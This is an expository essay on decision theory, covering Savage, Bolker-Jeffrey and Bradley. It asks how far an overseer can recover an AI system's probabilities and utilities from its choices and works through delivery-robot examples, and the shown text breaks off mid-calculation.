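# Recovering an AI system's beliefs and utilities from its choices over policies and counterfactual states

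## What it means to recover beliefs and utilities from choices

Decision theory describes an agent with two functions. A probability function gives how likely the agent takes each possibility to be, and a utility function gives how much the agent values each outcome. Together they determine which of several options the agent ought to take. Recovering beliefs and utilities means working backwards from the agent's choices to the probabilities and utilities behind them. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage worked on this problem in publications from 1931 to 1954, mainly to ground subjective probability in behaviour. Economists have since found practical uses for it, including forecasting and the study of how people process information (Tsakas 2023, *Belief identification by proxy*). The problem matters for AI oversight because the people responsible for a system can usually observe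 its choices more easily than they can find out what it believes or aims at.

Two delivery robots, A and B, each carry a parcel to the same fork in a road. The short road crosses an old bridge and takes one hour, but a robot that takes it loses its parcel if the bridge is out. The long road takes three hours whether or not the bridge is standing. Both robots take the long road.

| | Probability that the bridge is out | Utility: one hour | Utility: three hours | Utility: parcel lost | Value of short road | Value of long road |
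|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Robot B | 0.1 | 10 | 6 | −40 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the bridge is actually out one day in ten. Robot A then has an ordinary goal and a badly wrong belief, while robot B has an accurate belief and an extreme aversion to losing parcels. An overseer who sees only that the robot took the long road cannot tell which robot she has, and the two need different repairs. If she convinces robot A of the true figure, the value it puts on the short road rises from 5 to 9 and it changes its route. Robot B already has the true figure and will keep avoiding the bridge, along with any similar road where it correctly estimates a one-in-ten risk.

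Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, argues that it matters which pair of beliefs and utilities is the agent's real one, because people want to know beliefs for purposes other than predicting the agent's choices. An investor who asks a real-estate expert about future house prices is not trying to predict whether the expert will buy a house. Similarly, an overseer may want the robot's estimate of the bridge in order to decide whether to send a repair crew. Tsakas reports that some theorists have thought the difference unimportant, since every pair that fits an agent's preferences predicts the same choices. But this guarantees correct predictions only for the kind of option the preferences already cover, so the predictions may be wrong if the system later faces options of another kind.

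### Preference, utility and identifiability

An agent makes a choice when it takes one of the options available to it. A preference is a comparison between two options, whether or not the agent ever has to act on it. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage defines preference through choice. Roughly, a person prefers option f to option g if he would decide on f when he had to take one of the two. But a choice doesn't by itself distinguish preference from indifference, since someone who finds f and g equally good still has to take one of them. Savage considers adding a tiny bonus to one option in every state to see whether the choice follows the bonus. He concedes that this test partly begs the question, because the tester must already know what the person would count as a bonus. That problem matters more for an AI system whose goals are in doubt than for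 Savage's idealized person.

A probability function assigns each event a number from 0 to 1 and assigns 1 to the certain event. If two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Robot B's expected utility for the short road is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5.

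A representation theorem is a proof that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, some probability function and some utility function describe those preferences under a stated rule. Under the expected-utility rule, the agent prefers option f to option g exactly when f has the higher expected utility. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, describes the orthodox reading, on which preferences are basic and the two functions are mathematical constructs built from them. He defends the opposite order, in which probability and utility come first and determine what the agent ought to prefer. The uniqueness results hold on either reading, but it remains open to doubt whether the recovered functions are beliefs and goals in any fuller sense.

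Such theorems usually have an existence part (some pair fits) and a uniqueness part (how much the fitting pairs can differ). Recovery depends on uniqueness. Given a body of choice data and a decision rule, a feature of the agent is identifiable if it is the same in every probability-utility pair that would have produced those data. The single choice of the long road doesn't identify the robot's probability that the bridge is out, since 0.5 and 0.1 both fit. But if the robot prefers one-hour deliveries to three-hour ones whatever the state of the bridge, the choice does show that this probability is above zero, because otherwise the robot would have taken the short road.

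The collection can be large simply because the overseer has seen too few choices. She could tell robots A and B apart if she were able to offer them a bet on the bridge. Suppose one option delivers in one hour if the bridge is standing and in three if it is out, and the other option reverses the two times. Robot A values both options at 8 and is indifferent, while robot B values the first at 9.6 and the second at 6.4, so it chooses the first. A harder kind of ambiguity persists however many choices of a given kind the agent makes. It can be seen in the setting of Savage's theorem, where the options include every bet of this sort.

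### Savage's theorem and the assumption underneath it

Savage works with states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, a consequence is anything that may happen to the agent, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Every such function counts as an act, so two states of the bridge and three consequences give nine acts, including one that delivers the parcel in an hour only if the bridge is out. The agent must rank all nine, even if nobody could arrange some of them.

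His postulates restrict that ranking, and Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, states the first five compactly. P1 requires the ranking to be complete and transitive. P2, the sure-thing principle, requires the comparison of two acts to depend only on the states where they differ. P3 concerns constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state. If the agent prefers one consequence to another overall, it must also prefer it conditional on any event that it does not treat as virtually impossible. P4 requires that the agent's choice of which event to stake a prize on not depend on the prize. P5 requires only that the agent prefer some consequence to another. P6, a richness condition, requires that for any strict preference, the states can be divided so finely that changing either act within a single cell preserves the preference. This forces the set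 of states to be infinite, so the two-state bridge example illustrates the framework but does not satisfy P6. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences.

If the preferences satisfy these postulates, there is exactly one probability function and, up to a choice of scale and zero point, one utility function such that expected utility reproduces the ranking. Changing the scale and zero point is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Utilities of 10, 6 and 0 describe the same agent as 25, 17 and 5, which come from doubling each number and adding 5.

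Savage infers a person's probabilities from his choices between bets. To learn which of two eggs a man thinks is more likely to be good, Savage offers him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good. The experimenter also promises to exchange both eggs for two guaranteed to be good, whatever happens, so that the man has no other interest in the eggs. Without something like this promise, the dollar might be worth more to him if he had also lost his breakfast to a bad egg, and his pick would reflect that as well as his opinion.

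Often no such exchange is possible. In Tsakas's main example a man lies paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, and an observer wants to know how likely his wife thinks it that he will recover. An insurance policy costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent about buying it. Suppose her utility rises in proportion to money in each state, at a rate g₁ if he recovers and g₂ if he does not. Buying loses her 10 (in thousands) in the first state and gains her a net 90 in the second, so indifference means

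P(recovers) × g₁ × 10 = P(paralysed) × g₂ × 90.

If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, her probability that he will recover is 0.90. But she may well value money more if he recovers and she can spend it with him. If it is worth three times as much to her then, the same indifference implies a probability of 0.75, and if it is worth nine times as much, the probability is 0.50. Other insurance contracts would not distinguish these cases, because every bet she accepts or refuses depends on the product of an outcome's probability and how much she values money in that outcome.

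P3 and P4 don't exclude this, although they appear to. Tsakas distinguishes state-independent preferences from state-independent utilities. P3 requires only the former, and the wife satisfies it because she prefers more money to less in both states. The postulates guarantee that *some* probability-utility pair that fits her choices has the same utility function in every state, and Savage's uniqueness claim holds among pairs of that form. They don't guarantee that this pair matches her actual beliefs and utilities. According to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, models in Savage's framework get a unique probability by the convention that a constant act has constant utility, and no choice could refute that convention.

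If utilities can vary with the state, preferences place almost no constraint on beliefs, according to Baccelli (2021) in *Expected Utility in 3D*. Any probability function that gives every state some chance will fit the same preferences, provided the utilities in each state are rescaled to compensate (called reweighting below). One could therefore assign the same uniform probabilities to every agent who satisfies the postulates and attribute all their differences to goals. For example, a robot C could give the bridge the same one-in-ten chance of being out as robot B does, yet rank all nine acts exactly as robot A does, because it counts differences between deliveries nine times as heavily on days when the bridge is out. It might weight them this way because the village beyond the bridge has no other supplies on those days.

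The agent's choices do not fully determine even which states it regards as possible. Baccelli points out that the agent would make the same choices whether a state had probability zero or the agent found all consequences in it equally good. Utility is better determined, because within any state to which Savage's function gives positive probability, the order of the consequences and the relative sizes of the gaps between them are the same in all these representations. Only comparisons of the size of utilities between states are lost.

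Baccelli adds a less familiar source of freedom by letting the probabilities vary with the act. Consider an act that pays 49, 25 or 1 in three states. An agent with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 and utility equal to the payoff values it the same as a sure 25. So does an agent whose utility is the square root of the payoff and whose probabilities for this act are 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, because the expected root is 5, and 5 squared is 25. The second agent can be read as believing that it can shift the odds in its favour, but that doing so takes effort. With a suitable pair of functions for each act, the whole ranking stays the same. This seems a real possibility for any system that acts on the world it is uncertain about.

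Savage had a partial answer to cases where value seems to shift with the state. A man choosing between a bathing suit and a tennis racket for a picnic may reverse his preference on learning that there will be no water nearby. Savage replies that the real consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, which keep their value, rather than owning a bathing suit. But the theory then needs a constant act that provides the refreshing swim even where there is no water. In correspondence with the economist Robert Aumann, which Tsakas quotes, Savage granted that "the problem is serious" and said he would live with it until something better turned up.

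### Four kinds of option

Savage's acts are one of several kinds of option, and what we can determine about an AI system's beliefs and utilities from its choices depends on which kind it is choosing between. The fork in the road can provide examples of every kind.

A proposition is a way the world might be, treated as a set of possible worlds. For example, "the robot takes the short road" contains worlds where the bridge stands and worlds where it is out, but it does not specify what happens in each. In the theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, an agent values a proposition by averaging the values of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The agent can also rank propositions that nobody can choose, such as "the bridge is out".

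A Savage act specifies what happens in each state, such as a one-hour delivery if the bridge is standing and a lost parcel if it is out. This specification doesn't depend on the agent's probabilities, and the theory allows consequences to be paired with states in any way.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. If the fork has a warning lamp that shows red or green and is not wholly reliable, the robot has four policies: always take the short route, always take the long one, take the short route on green and the long one on red, or do the reverse. Savage would treat these policies as acts in his own framework, since he proposes treating the choice of a whole plan as a single decision made in advance. He calls this idea "utterly ridiculous" when it is extended to planning one's entire life, and restricts it to small, artificially bounded problems.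 Two lamp colours and two bridge conditions make four states, and three possible consequences in each state make 81 acts. The policies correspond to only four of these acts, so a theorem that requires a ranking of all 81 is not guaranteed to hold for an agent that ranks only those four.

A counterfactual state specifies what is actually the case and what would have been the case under other suppositions. Suppose the robot took the long road and delivered the parcel in three hours. In one such state, it would have delivered the parcel in one hour if it had taken the short road; in another, it would have lost the parcel on the short road. An agent may rank these states differently, for example because it minds having passed up a faster delivery. Describing only what the robot did and what the customer received can't capture that preference, because both are the same in the two states.

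The term "non-propositional" describes how a theory treats policies and counterfactual states. Any policy has a matching proposition, namely that the robot follows it. These propositions differ even when the policies produce the same behavior. For example, if the lamp shows green, a robot that always takes the short road behaves like one that takes it only on green. When a policy is treated as a proposition, its value is an average over the worlds where the robot follows it. A policy treated as a function from observations to actions has parts, so the theorist can ask what each part contributes and swap one while holding the rest fixed. The two treatments therefore allow different assumptions about preferences, even though the policy is the same.

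### Rankings and records of choice

All the theorems start from a full ranking, which no one ever observes. In Savage's example, a hot man likes a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. If he is offered all three, he takes the swim, which doesn't reveal his preference between the other two. Asking him to choose between those afterwards doesn't reveal it either, because he would then be choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. Savage credits W. Allen Wallis with a way around this, in which the man ranks all three, knowing that the experimenter will draw two at random and give him whichever he ranked higher. It is then in his interest to rank them honestly, provided that he thinks every pair could be drawn and that the draw itself doesn't affect what he wants.

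Some of this is easier with software, because an overseer can often restart a system and offer it a different pair of acts. But one choice from the robot's nine acts settles at most 8 of the 36 pairwise comparisons, and with ten states instead of two there are 59,049 acts and about 1.7 billion pairs. Savage's theorem assumes infinitely many states, so no finite record of choices could contain all the comparisons it requires.

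The hidden part of the ranking can matter in practice. Easwaran contrasts his project with Martin Peterson's, which aims to say only which options are best. Easwaran also wants to rank the rest, on the ground that some ways of being irrational are worse than others. An overseer would want the full ranking in order to predict what a robot will do when its top choice is unavailable. If a landslide closes the long road, the robot's next move depends on how it ranks the bridge against turning back, and even a thousand trips by the long road give no direct evidence about that.

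## The Bolker-Jeffrey theorem and the freedom it leaves

Savage's theory requires an agent to rank acts that nobody could arrange. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gamble that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin toss can't change the weather, so a person has to imagine a world with different causes and effects to rank this gamble. Jeffrey's theory, published in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), avoids such gambles, and Broome reports that Jeffrey considered this its main advantage. The agent ranks only propositions, each with the probability the agent already gives it. But such a ranking reveals less about the agent's beliefs.

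### Acts, states and outcomes in one algebra

In Jeffrey's theory, "the robot takes the short road", "the bridge is out" and "the parcel arrives within an hour" are all propositions, and the robot has a probability and a desirability for each. An act is just a proposition that the robot can make true. The propositions form a Boolean algebra, so if X and Y are among them, "not X" and "X or Y" (written X ∨ Y) are too. They also include ⊤, which is true in every possible world, and the contradiction ⊥, which is true in none.

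If X and Y can't both be true, then

P(X ∨ Y) = P(X) + P(Y)

U(X ∨ Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

where P is probability and U is desirability. Suppose a robot gives probability 0.2 to taking the short road with the bridge standing, which has desirability 10, and probability 0.05 to taking it with the bridge out, which has desirability 0. The desirability of taking the short road is then (0.2 × 10 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.25 = 8. This calculation puts the chance that the bridge is out at one in five, given that the robot takes the short road. The robot may think the bridge much more likely to be out on other days, perhaps because dispatchers favour the short road after an inspection. Savage's rule has no room for this difference, since it gives each state the same probability whichever act the agent takes.

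The value of every proposition in the algebra depends on probabilities, unlike the value of Savage's consequences. Broome illustrates this with Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp, and might then drown, so how much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. The value of swimming and getting cramp also depends on probabilities, as does the value of any more detailed description.

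A ranking of propositions measures how welcome each would be as news, and an agent may not choose the act that ranks highest. Broome illustrates this with a prisoners' dilemma between twins who think alike. If both act nice, each gets 5, and if both act nasty, each gets 1. If only one acts nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose you are 90% confident that your twin will do as you do. Acting nice then has desirability 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nasty has desirability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet acting nasty gives you more whatever your twin does, and your act doesn't influence hers, so most people think you should act nasty. Broome accepts this as an objection to using Jeffrey's theory to guide decisions, but not to using it as an account of which prospects are better. An overseer who wants to apply the theory to a robot's choices therefore has to assume that the robot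 takes whichever act it would most welcome as news.

### What Bolker assumed and what each assumption does

Bolker proved the mathematical result behind the theory in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and interpreted it for decision theorists in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). He assumes that the algebra is complete and atomless. A complete algebra contains the disjunction of any collection of mutually incompatible members, even an infinite one. In an atomless algebra, every proposition except ⊥ divides into narrower propositions that are still possible, so no member picks out a single possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defends the second assumption by observing that any proposition can be split according to how some coin would land if tossed.

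The agent ranks every member of the algebra except ⊥. The ranking must be complete and transitive, which places all the propositions in a single order. It must also be continuous, which roughly means that a small enough change to a proposition can't make its position in the ranking jump. Continuity allows real numbers to represent the positions.

The averaging axiom applies to any two incompatible propositions X and Y. If the agent prefers X to Y, it must rank X ∨ Y strictly between them, and if it is indifferent between X and Y, it must rank X ∨ Y equally with both. This resembles the independence axiom in other expected utility theories, but Broome points out that it is much weaker. Independence applies to mixtures of two prospects in any proportions, whereas propositions combine only in proportion to the probabilities they already have.

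Averaging also excludes propositions with probability zero. If Y had probability zero, X ∨ Y would have the same desirability as X, even if the agent liked Y much less. According to Broome, Bolker's response is that we can leave such propositions out of the algebra. But then, as James Joyce (1999) describes in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, an agent that is certain of what it will do can't compare the desirability of the acts it is sure it won't perform. If the robot were certain that it would take the long road, the theory wouldn't rank the bridge against turning back.

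The remaining axiom, impartiality, is harder to motivate. Suppose X and Y are incompatible and equally desirable. To test whether the agent thinks them equally probable, we can join each to a third incompatible proposition Z that is more desirable and see which disjunction the agent prefers. For example, let X and Y have desirability 0 and probabilities 0.1 and 0.3, and let Z have desirability 10 and probability 0.1. Then X ∨ Z has desirability 5 and Y ∨ Z has desirability 2.5. The agent prefers X ∨ Z because X is less probable than Y and so lowers the average desirability less. If X and Y were equally probable, the agent would be indifferent. Impartiality requires that if the agent is indifferent with one such Z, it must be indifferent with every Z that is incompatible with X and Y, unless Z is exactly as desirable as they are.

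Jeffrey admitted that this axiom "is there because we need it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Broome also finds it unsatisfactory that the explanation of the test already assumes expected utility, which the axioms are supposed to establish. But he adds that P4, Savage's axiom about staking prizes on events, has the same defect.

Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* explains what averaging and impartiality each contribute to the proof. Write V(X) for the product P(X)U(X). For any number x, the quantity xP(X) − V(X) is zero if x is the desirability of X and positive if x is higher. It is also additive, so its value for a disjunction of incompatible propositions is the sum of its values for each. Averaging and continuity guarantee that there is a function j(x, X) that is additive for each x, rises with x for each X, and is zero when x is the desirability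 of X. But they don't guarantee that j has the form xP(X) − V(X), so the ranking may not come from a single probability function. Impartiality holds exactly when the additive functions for all values of x are combinations of just two, which can then serve as P and V. In the slides for his 1998 talk, also titled *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker compares impartiality to the parallel postulate in geometry and calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

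Given all these assumptions, there is a probability function P and an additive function V, which may be negative, such that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when V(X)/P(X) is greater than V(Y)/P(Y). The quotient V(X)/P(X) is the desirability U(X).

### Why other pairs fit the same ranking

We can draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin, with its probability P as the horizontal coordinate and V as the vertical one. The arrow for a disjunction of two incompatible propositions is the sum of their arrows, because P and V are both additive. The desirability of a proposition is the slope of its arrow. Every ranked proposition has positive probability, so its arrow points to the right, and more desirable propositions have arrows further anticlockwise. The contradiction ⊥ has an arrow of zero length, which has no slope, so it is not ranked.

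The ranking depends only on the order of the arrows around the origin, so we can change the coordinates in any way that preserves sums and keeps this order. Let

P′(X) = cV(X) + dP(X)

V′(X) = aV(X) + bP(X)

for some constants a, b, c and d. Substituting P(X)U(X) for V(X), and dividing V′ by P′ to get the new desirability, gives

P′(X) = P(X)(cU(X) + d)

U′(X) = (aU(X) + b) / (cU(X) + d).

This is the Bolker transformation. For P′ to be a probability function, cU(X) + d must be positive for every ranked proposition, and cU(⊤) + d must equal 1. For the ranking to stay the same, ad − bc must be positive. We can confirm this last condition by subtracting one new desirability from another:

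U′(X) − U′(Y) = (ad − bc)(U(X) − U(Y)) / [(cU(X) + d)(cU(Y) + d)].

The denominator is positive, so the new difference has the same sign as the old one exactly when ad − bc is positive.

By Bolker's uniqueness theorem, no other pairs fit the ranking. Suppose that P′ and V′ also fit it. Take a proposition Z that is neither at the top nor at the bottom of the ranking, and let its desirability be z under the original pair and z′ under the other. Write m(X) for V(X) − zP(X) and m′(X) for V′(X) − z′P′(X). Both are positive if the agent prefers X to Z, zero if it is indifferent and negative if it prefers Z. If m and m′ were not proportional, then because the algebra is atomless, we could join part of a proposition above Z to part of one below it so that the two parts cancelled in m but not in m′. The signs would then disagree, so m′ must be a positive multiple of m. Repeating the argument with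 a proposition at another level gives a second such equation. Solving the two equations for P′ and V′ shows that each is a combination of P and V, as the transformation requires.

If c is zero, d must be 1, and the transformation only changes the scale and zero point of utility, which Savage's theorem also allows. Any other value of c changes the probabilities as well. Broome simplifies the formulas by setting the desirability of ⊤ to zero in every description, which makes b zero and d equal to 1:

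P′(X) = P(X)(1 + cU(X))

U′(X) = aU(X) / (1 + cU(X)).

Since a only sets the scale, the only other freedom is the choice of c. A negative c makes the agent more pessimistic by lowering the probability of everything better than ⊤, but it also raises the desirability of those propositions to compensate. This is much less freedom than reweighting allows in Savage's setting, but it can still hide something an overseer would care about.

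### Two paths and two worlds

Suppose a robot must choose between a left path and a right path, and it doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. In L-world the left path is good and the right path is bad. In R-world the reverse is true, but the difference in value between the paths is smaller. The robot gives the same probability to each of the four combinations of path and world. We can divide each combination further by coin tosses the robot doesn't care about, so that the algebra is atomless. The table shows the original description and the one produced by a Bolker transformation with a = 1, b = 0, c = −1/2 and d = 1.

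| | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-world, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| L-world, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| R-world, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| R-world, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |

In the original description, the left path has desirability (0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × (−0.5)) / 0.5 = 0.25, and the right path has −0.25. After the transformation they have about 0.29 and −0.22, so the robot still prefers to go left.

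The two descriptions differ in what the robot would learn from its own choice. In the original description, R-world has probability 0.5 whichever path the robot takes. After the transformation, the probability of R-world is 0.3125 / 0.4375, or about 0.71, if the robot goes left, and about 0.33 if it goes right. The robot now treats going left as evidence that it is in the world where left is the wrong way. It still goes left, because the good result in L-world is now worth 2, which outweighs the greater chance of being in R-world. If an overseer saw the robot go left and used its beliefs to work out where it is, the probability of R-world would be 0.5 under the original description and about 0.71 under the transformed one.

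If c is +1/2 instead, going left is evidence for L-world, and R-world has probability 0.33 given the left path and 0.71 given the right. As c varies over its permitted range, from −1 to 1, the probability of R-world given the left path takes every value between 1 and 0.2. So we can't tell from the robot's full ranking of propositions whether it treats its act as evidence about the world or, if it does, which world it takes the act to support.

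The robot's probability that it will go left also changes, from 0.5 to 0.4375 when c is −1/2 and to 0.5625 when c is +1/2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi argued that an agent's probabilities for its own acts have no sensible interpretation, while Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz have defended them as meaningful and often necessary for deliberation. Giving up these probabilities wouldn't remove the ambiguity in the example, because the probabilities of the two worlds given each path change too, and valuing the paths with Jeffrey's formula requires them.

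### What every fitting pair agrees on

Every fitting pair gives the same order of preference, by construction, and the same relative probabilities for equally desirable propositions. If U(X) = U(Y), the transformation multiplies the probabilities of X and Y by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. These are the propositions that the impartiality test can compare. For example, suppose the robot doesn't care how a coin lands. If one fitting pair gives heads and tails equal probability given that the robot is in L-world and goes left, then every fitting pair does.

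For propositions level with ⊤, the factor is 1, so even their absolute probabilities stay the same. L-world and R-world are both such propositions, because the good and bad paths in each average to zero. The overseer can therefore tell that the robot thinks the two worlds equally likely, but not whether it thinks its path has any bearing on which world it is in.

She can't rely on comparisons of probability between propositions that differ in desirability. In the original description, the robot thinks it equally likely that it is in L-world going left and that it is in L-world going right, but after the transformation it thinks the second three times as likely. In an infinite algebra of this sort, any change in the probabilities reverses, creates or removes a difference in likelihood somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes explain why, citing C. Villegas's 1964 proof that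 two probability functions on such an algebra are identical if they rank all propositions in the same order of likelihood.

Choices also determine utilities less fully than in Savage's theory, where they identify the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. The original desirabilities 0, 0.5 and 1 are evenly spaced, but c = −1/2 turns them into 0, 0.67 and 2, so the upper gap becomes twice the lower one. But for four levels of desirability p, q, r and s, from best to worst, the quantity (p − r)(q − s) / [(p − s)(q − r)] is the same in every fitting pair, because the factors introduced by the transformation cancel. For the four combinations in the table, it is 1.125 before and after the transformation. This number is of limited use for finding out how much the robot minds a bad result.

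One additional fact is enough to remove the ambiguity. If the overseer knew that the robot didn't regard its path as evidence about the world, she could conclude that c is zero. Alternatively, if she knew the robot's probability for any one proposition X that it doesn't value equally with ⊤, she could solve P′(X) = P(X)(1 + cU(X)) for c.

### How extreme desirabilities limit the freedom

Because 1 + cU(X) must be positive everywhere, the agent's most extreme desirabilities limit how much its probabilities can vary. If the desirability of ⊤ stays at zero and desirability has an upper bound B and a lower bound −W, then c must lie between −1/B and 1/W. It can equal one of these limits only if no proposition reaches the corresponding bound. In the two-path example, B and W are both 1 and the robot reaches both bounds, so c had to lie strictly between −1 and 1.

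Suppose we add some very unlikely propositions to the example, with desirabilities as high as 1,000 and as low as −1,000, while keeping ⊤ at zero. Then c must lie between −0.001 and 0.001. The probability of R-world given the left path, which could previously be anything from 0.2 to 1, must now be between about 0.4996 and 0.5004. The robot only has to rank these extreme possibilities consistently with everything else, and doesn't have to encounter any of them.

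If desirability is unbounded both above and below, c must be zero. A negative c would make 1 + cU(X) negative for a sufficiently good proposition, and a positive c would make it negative for a sufficiently bad one. The probabilities are then unique, and utility is unique up to scale and zero point. In the picture of arrows, some arrows point almost straight up and others almost straight down, so the vertical axis is the only line through the origin that keeps them all on one side. If desirability is bounded in at least one direction, that line can be tilted, and each permitted tilt gives a different probability function.

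Desirability must be unbounded both above and below to rule out a nonzero c. If it is unbounded above but bounded below, a small positive c is still allowed, and U′(X) = aU(X)/(1 + cU(X)) then never exceeds a/c. The same ranking therefore fits both a description in which the agent's utilities are unbounded above and one in which they are bounded. Broome concludes that unbounded utility needn't involve extreme desirability. An overseer worried that a system has goals of unlimited value might be worrying about a feature of her chosen description if the system's utilities are bounded below.

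Most decision theories exclude unbounded utilities because of the St. Petersburg paradox. If there are prizes with utilities 2, 4, 8 and so on without end, a theorist can construct a gamble that gives them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the gamble's expected utility, so the total is infinite. Jeffrey's theory uses the agent's own probabilities, so the theorist can't assign these probabilities to the prizes. If the agent gives the prizes probabilities that shrink faster, such as 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, they add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the total is finite.

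Unboundedness is hard to recognize, though, which seriously weakens it as a practical remedy. Broome observes that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey explains what is special about the preferences of an agent whose utilities are unbounded in both directions. Such an agent has no best or worst proposition, but neither do some agents with bounded utilities. Jeffrey gave a necessary and sufficient condition for unboundedness, but Broome calls it "intuitively opaque". Having only a finite record of choices makes the problem worse, since any finite set of comparisons that fits unbounded utilities also fits bounded ones.

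### Whether belief and value are separable

Some people conclude from the transformation that probability and utility have no meaning apart from each other. On this view, an agent's preferences correspond to the arrows, and we add the axes ourselves. A probability then expresses how much the agent cares about what happens in a possible world, and there is no further fact about how likely the agent thinks that world is.

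A special case of the transformation illustrates this view. If we add 2 to each of the robot's utilities in the two-path example and then halve the results, we get 1.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25, which are all positive and average 1. Multiplying each by its probability gives 0.375, 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.3125, which add up to 1 and are the same probabilities that the transformation produces when c is +1/2. So the product of probability and utility in one description can be the probability in another. Both quantities are additive, and the ranking does not determine which is the real measure of belief.

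Critics reply that this ambiguity arises because the theorem starts from preferences alone. It expresses a preference relation as a quotient whose denominator is called "probability", so they find it unsurprising that a different quotient can express the same relation. If we first established what the agent believes, they argue, for example from rules about how beliefs should respond to evidence, its preferences would then determine its utilities up to scale and zero point.

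The critics seem right that the theorem doesn't establish inseparability. It shows that preferences between propositions don't determine c. Concluding that c has no true value requires the further premise that there is nothing more to belief than preference. The exception for unbounded utilities also counts against the stronger view. It would be strange if a robot's opinion about which world it was in became a real opinion only once it could also rank arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad possibilities. But the critics' reply doesn't help an overseer who has only the ranking. She also can't use Savage's theorem to show which description is correct, since its unique probabilities depend on a convention too.

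Reactions to the theorem have depended on what people expect preferences to reveal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the lack of uniqueness may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, since they have traditionally been sceptical of claims about beliefs that preferences can't establish. Joyce thinks the theory is right to leave beliefs underdetermined, because reasonable conditions on preference shouldn't be enough to determine them. He obtains unique probabilities by also using the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely. Richard Bradley obtains them from preferences alone, by having the agent rank conditionals as well as ordinary propositions.

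## How Bradley's theorem uses conditionals to fix the probabilities

In his dissertation, *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), Bradley treated the lack of unique probabilities in Jeffrey's theory as a formal statement of a wider problem: an agent's behaviour doesn't settle which beliefs and desires we should attribute to it. His solution was to give the agent more to rank. He published a theorem about preferences between conditional sentences in *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals* (1998) and a second theorem in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (2006), which appeared in *Theory and Decision* in 2007. In both theorems, the agent's ranking fixes a single probability function.

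A conditional prospect has the form "if f, then g", written f→g. One of Bradley's examples is that if it rains tomorrow, the trip to the seaside will be cancelled. A conjunction of several conditionals can also be a prospect, as in "if the bridge is standing, the parcel arrives within an hour, and if the bridge is out, the parcel is lost". This conjunction covers every case, because exactly one of its if-clauses is true. Savage would treat it as an act.

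To prefer one conditional to another is to prefer that the first be true, or to welcome it more as news. The agent judges this using its present beliefs, so it doesn't have to compare how good g would seem after learning f with how good another proposition would seem after learning something else. Bradley counts this as a strength of the theory, since some rival theories seem to require comparisons between different points of view.

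### Two formulas for the value of a conditional

Bradley's V(X) is the desirability of X, written U(X) in the formulas above, not the product P(X)U(X). He sets V(⊤) to zero, so a prospect has positive desirability if it is better news than no news. We can think of ⊤ as the status quo. As before, fg means that f and g are both true, and ¬f means that f is false.

If f₁, …, fₙ cover every case without overlapping, the conjunction of the conditionals fᵢ→gᵢ has desirability

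V = P(f₁)V(f₁g₁) + … + P(fₙ)V(fₙgₙ).

This resembles Savage's expected-utility rule, but V(fᵢgᵢ) is the value of gᵢ together with fᵢ, so the value of an outcome can depend on the state in which it occurs. A single conditional has desirability

V(f→g) = (V(fg) − V(f))P(f).

The difference V(fg) − V(f) is the desirability of g given f. In *Conditional desirability* (1999), Bradley describes this as part of the agent's present attitudes, rather than an attitude the agent would acquire if it learned that f was true.

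The second formula follows from the first. The conditional f→g leaves open what happens if f is false, so it is the same prospect as "if f, then g, and if not f, then not f". By the first formula, its desirability is P(f)V(fg) + P(¬f)V(¬f). Jeffrey's averaging rule gives P(f)V(f) + P(¬f)V(¬f) = V(⊤) = 0, so we can replace P(¬f)V(¬f) with −P(f)V(f), which yields the second formula.

### A comparison that separates the two models

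The two descriptions of the robot at the fork rank all propositions alike and give each world probability 0.5. But they disagree about the prospect "if the robot is in L-world, it goes right, and if it is in R-world, it goes right". In the original description, this has desirability

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25,

which is worse than the status quo. In the description produced by the Bolker transformation with c = −1/2, it has desirability

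0.5 × (−0.67) + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0,

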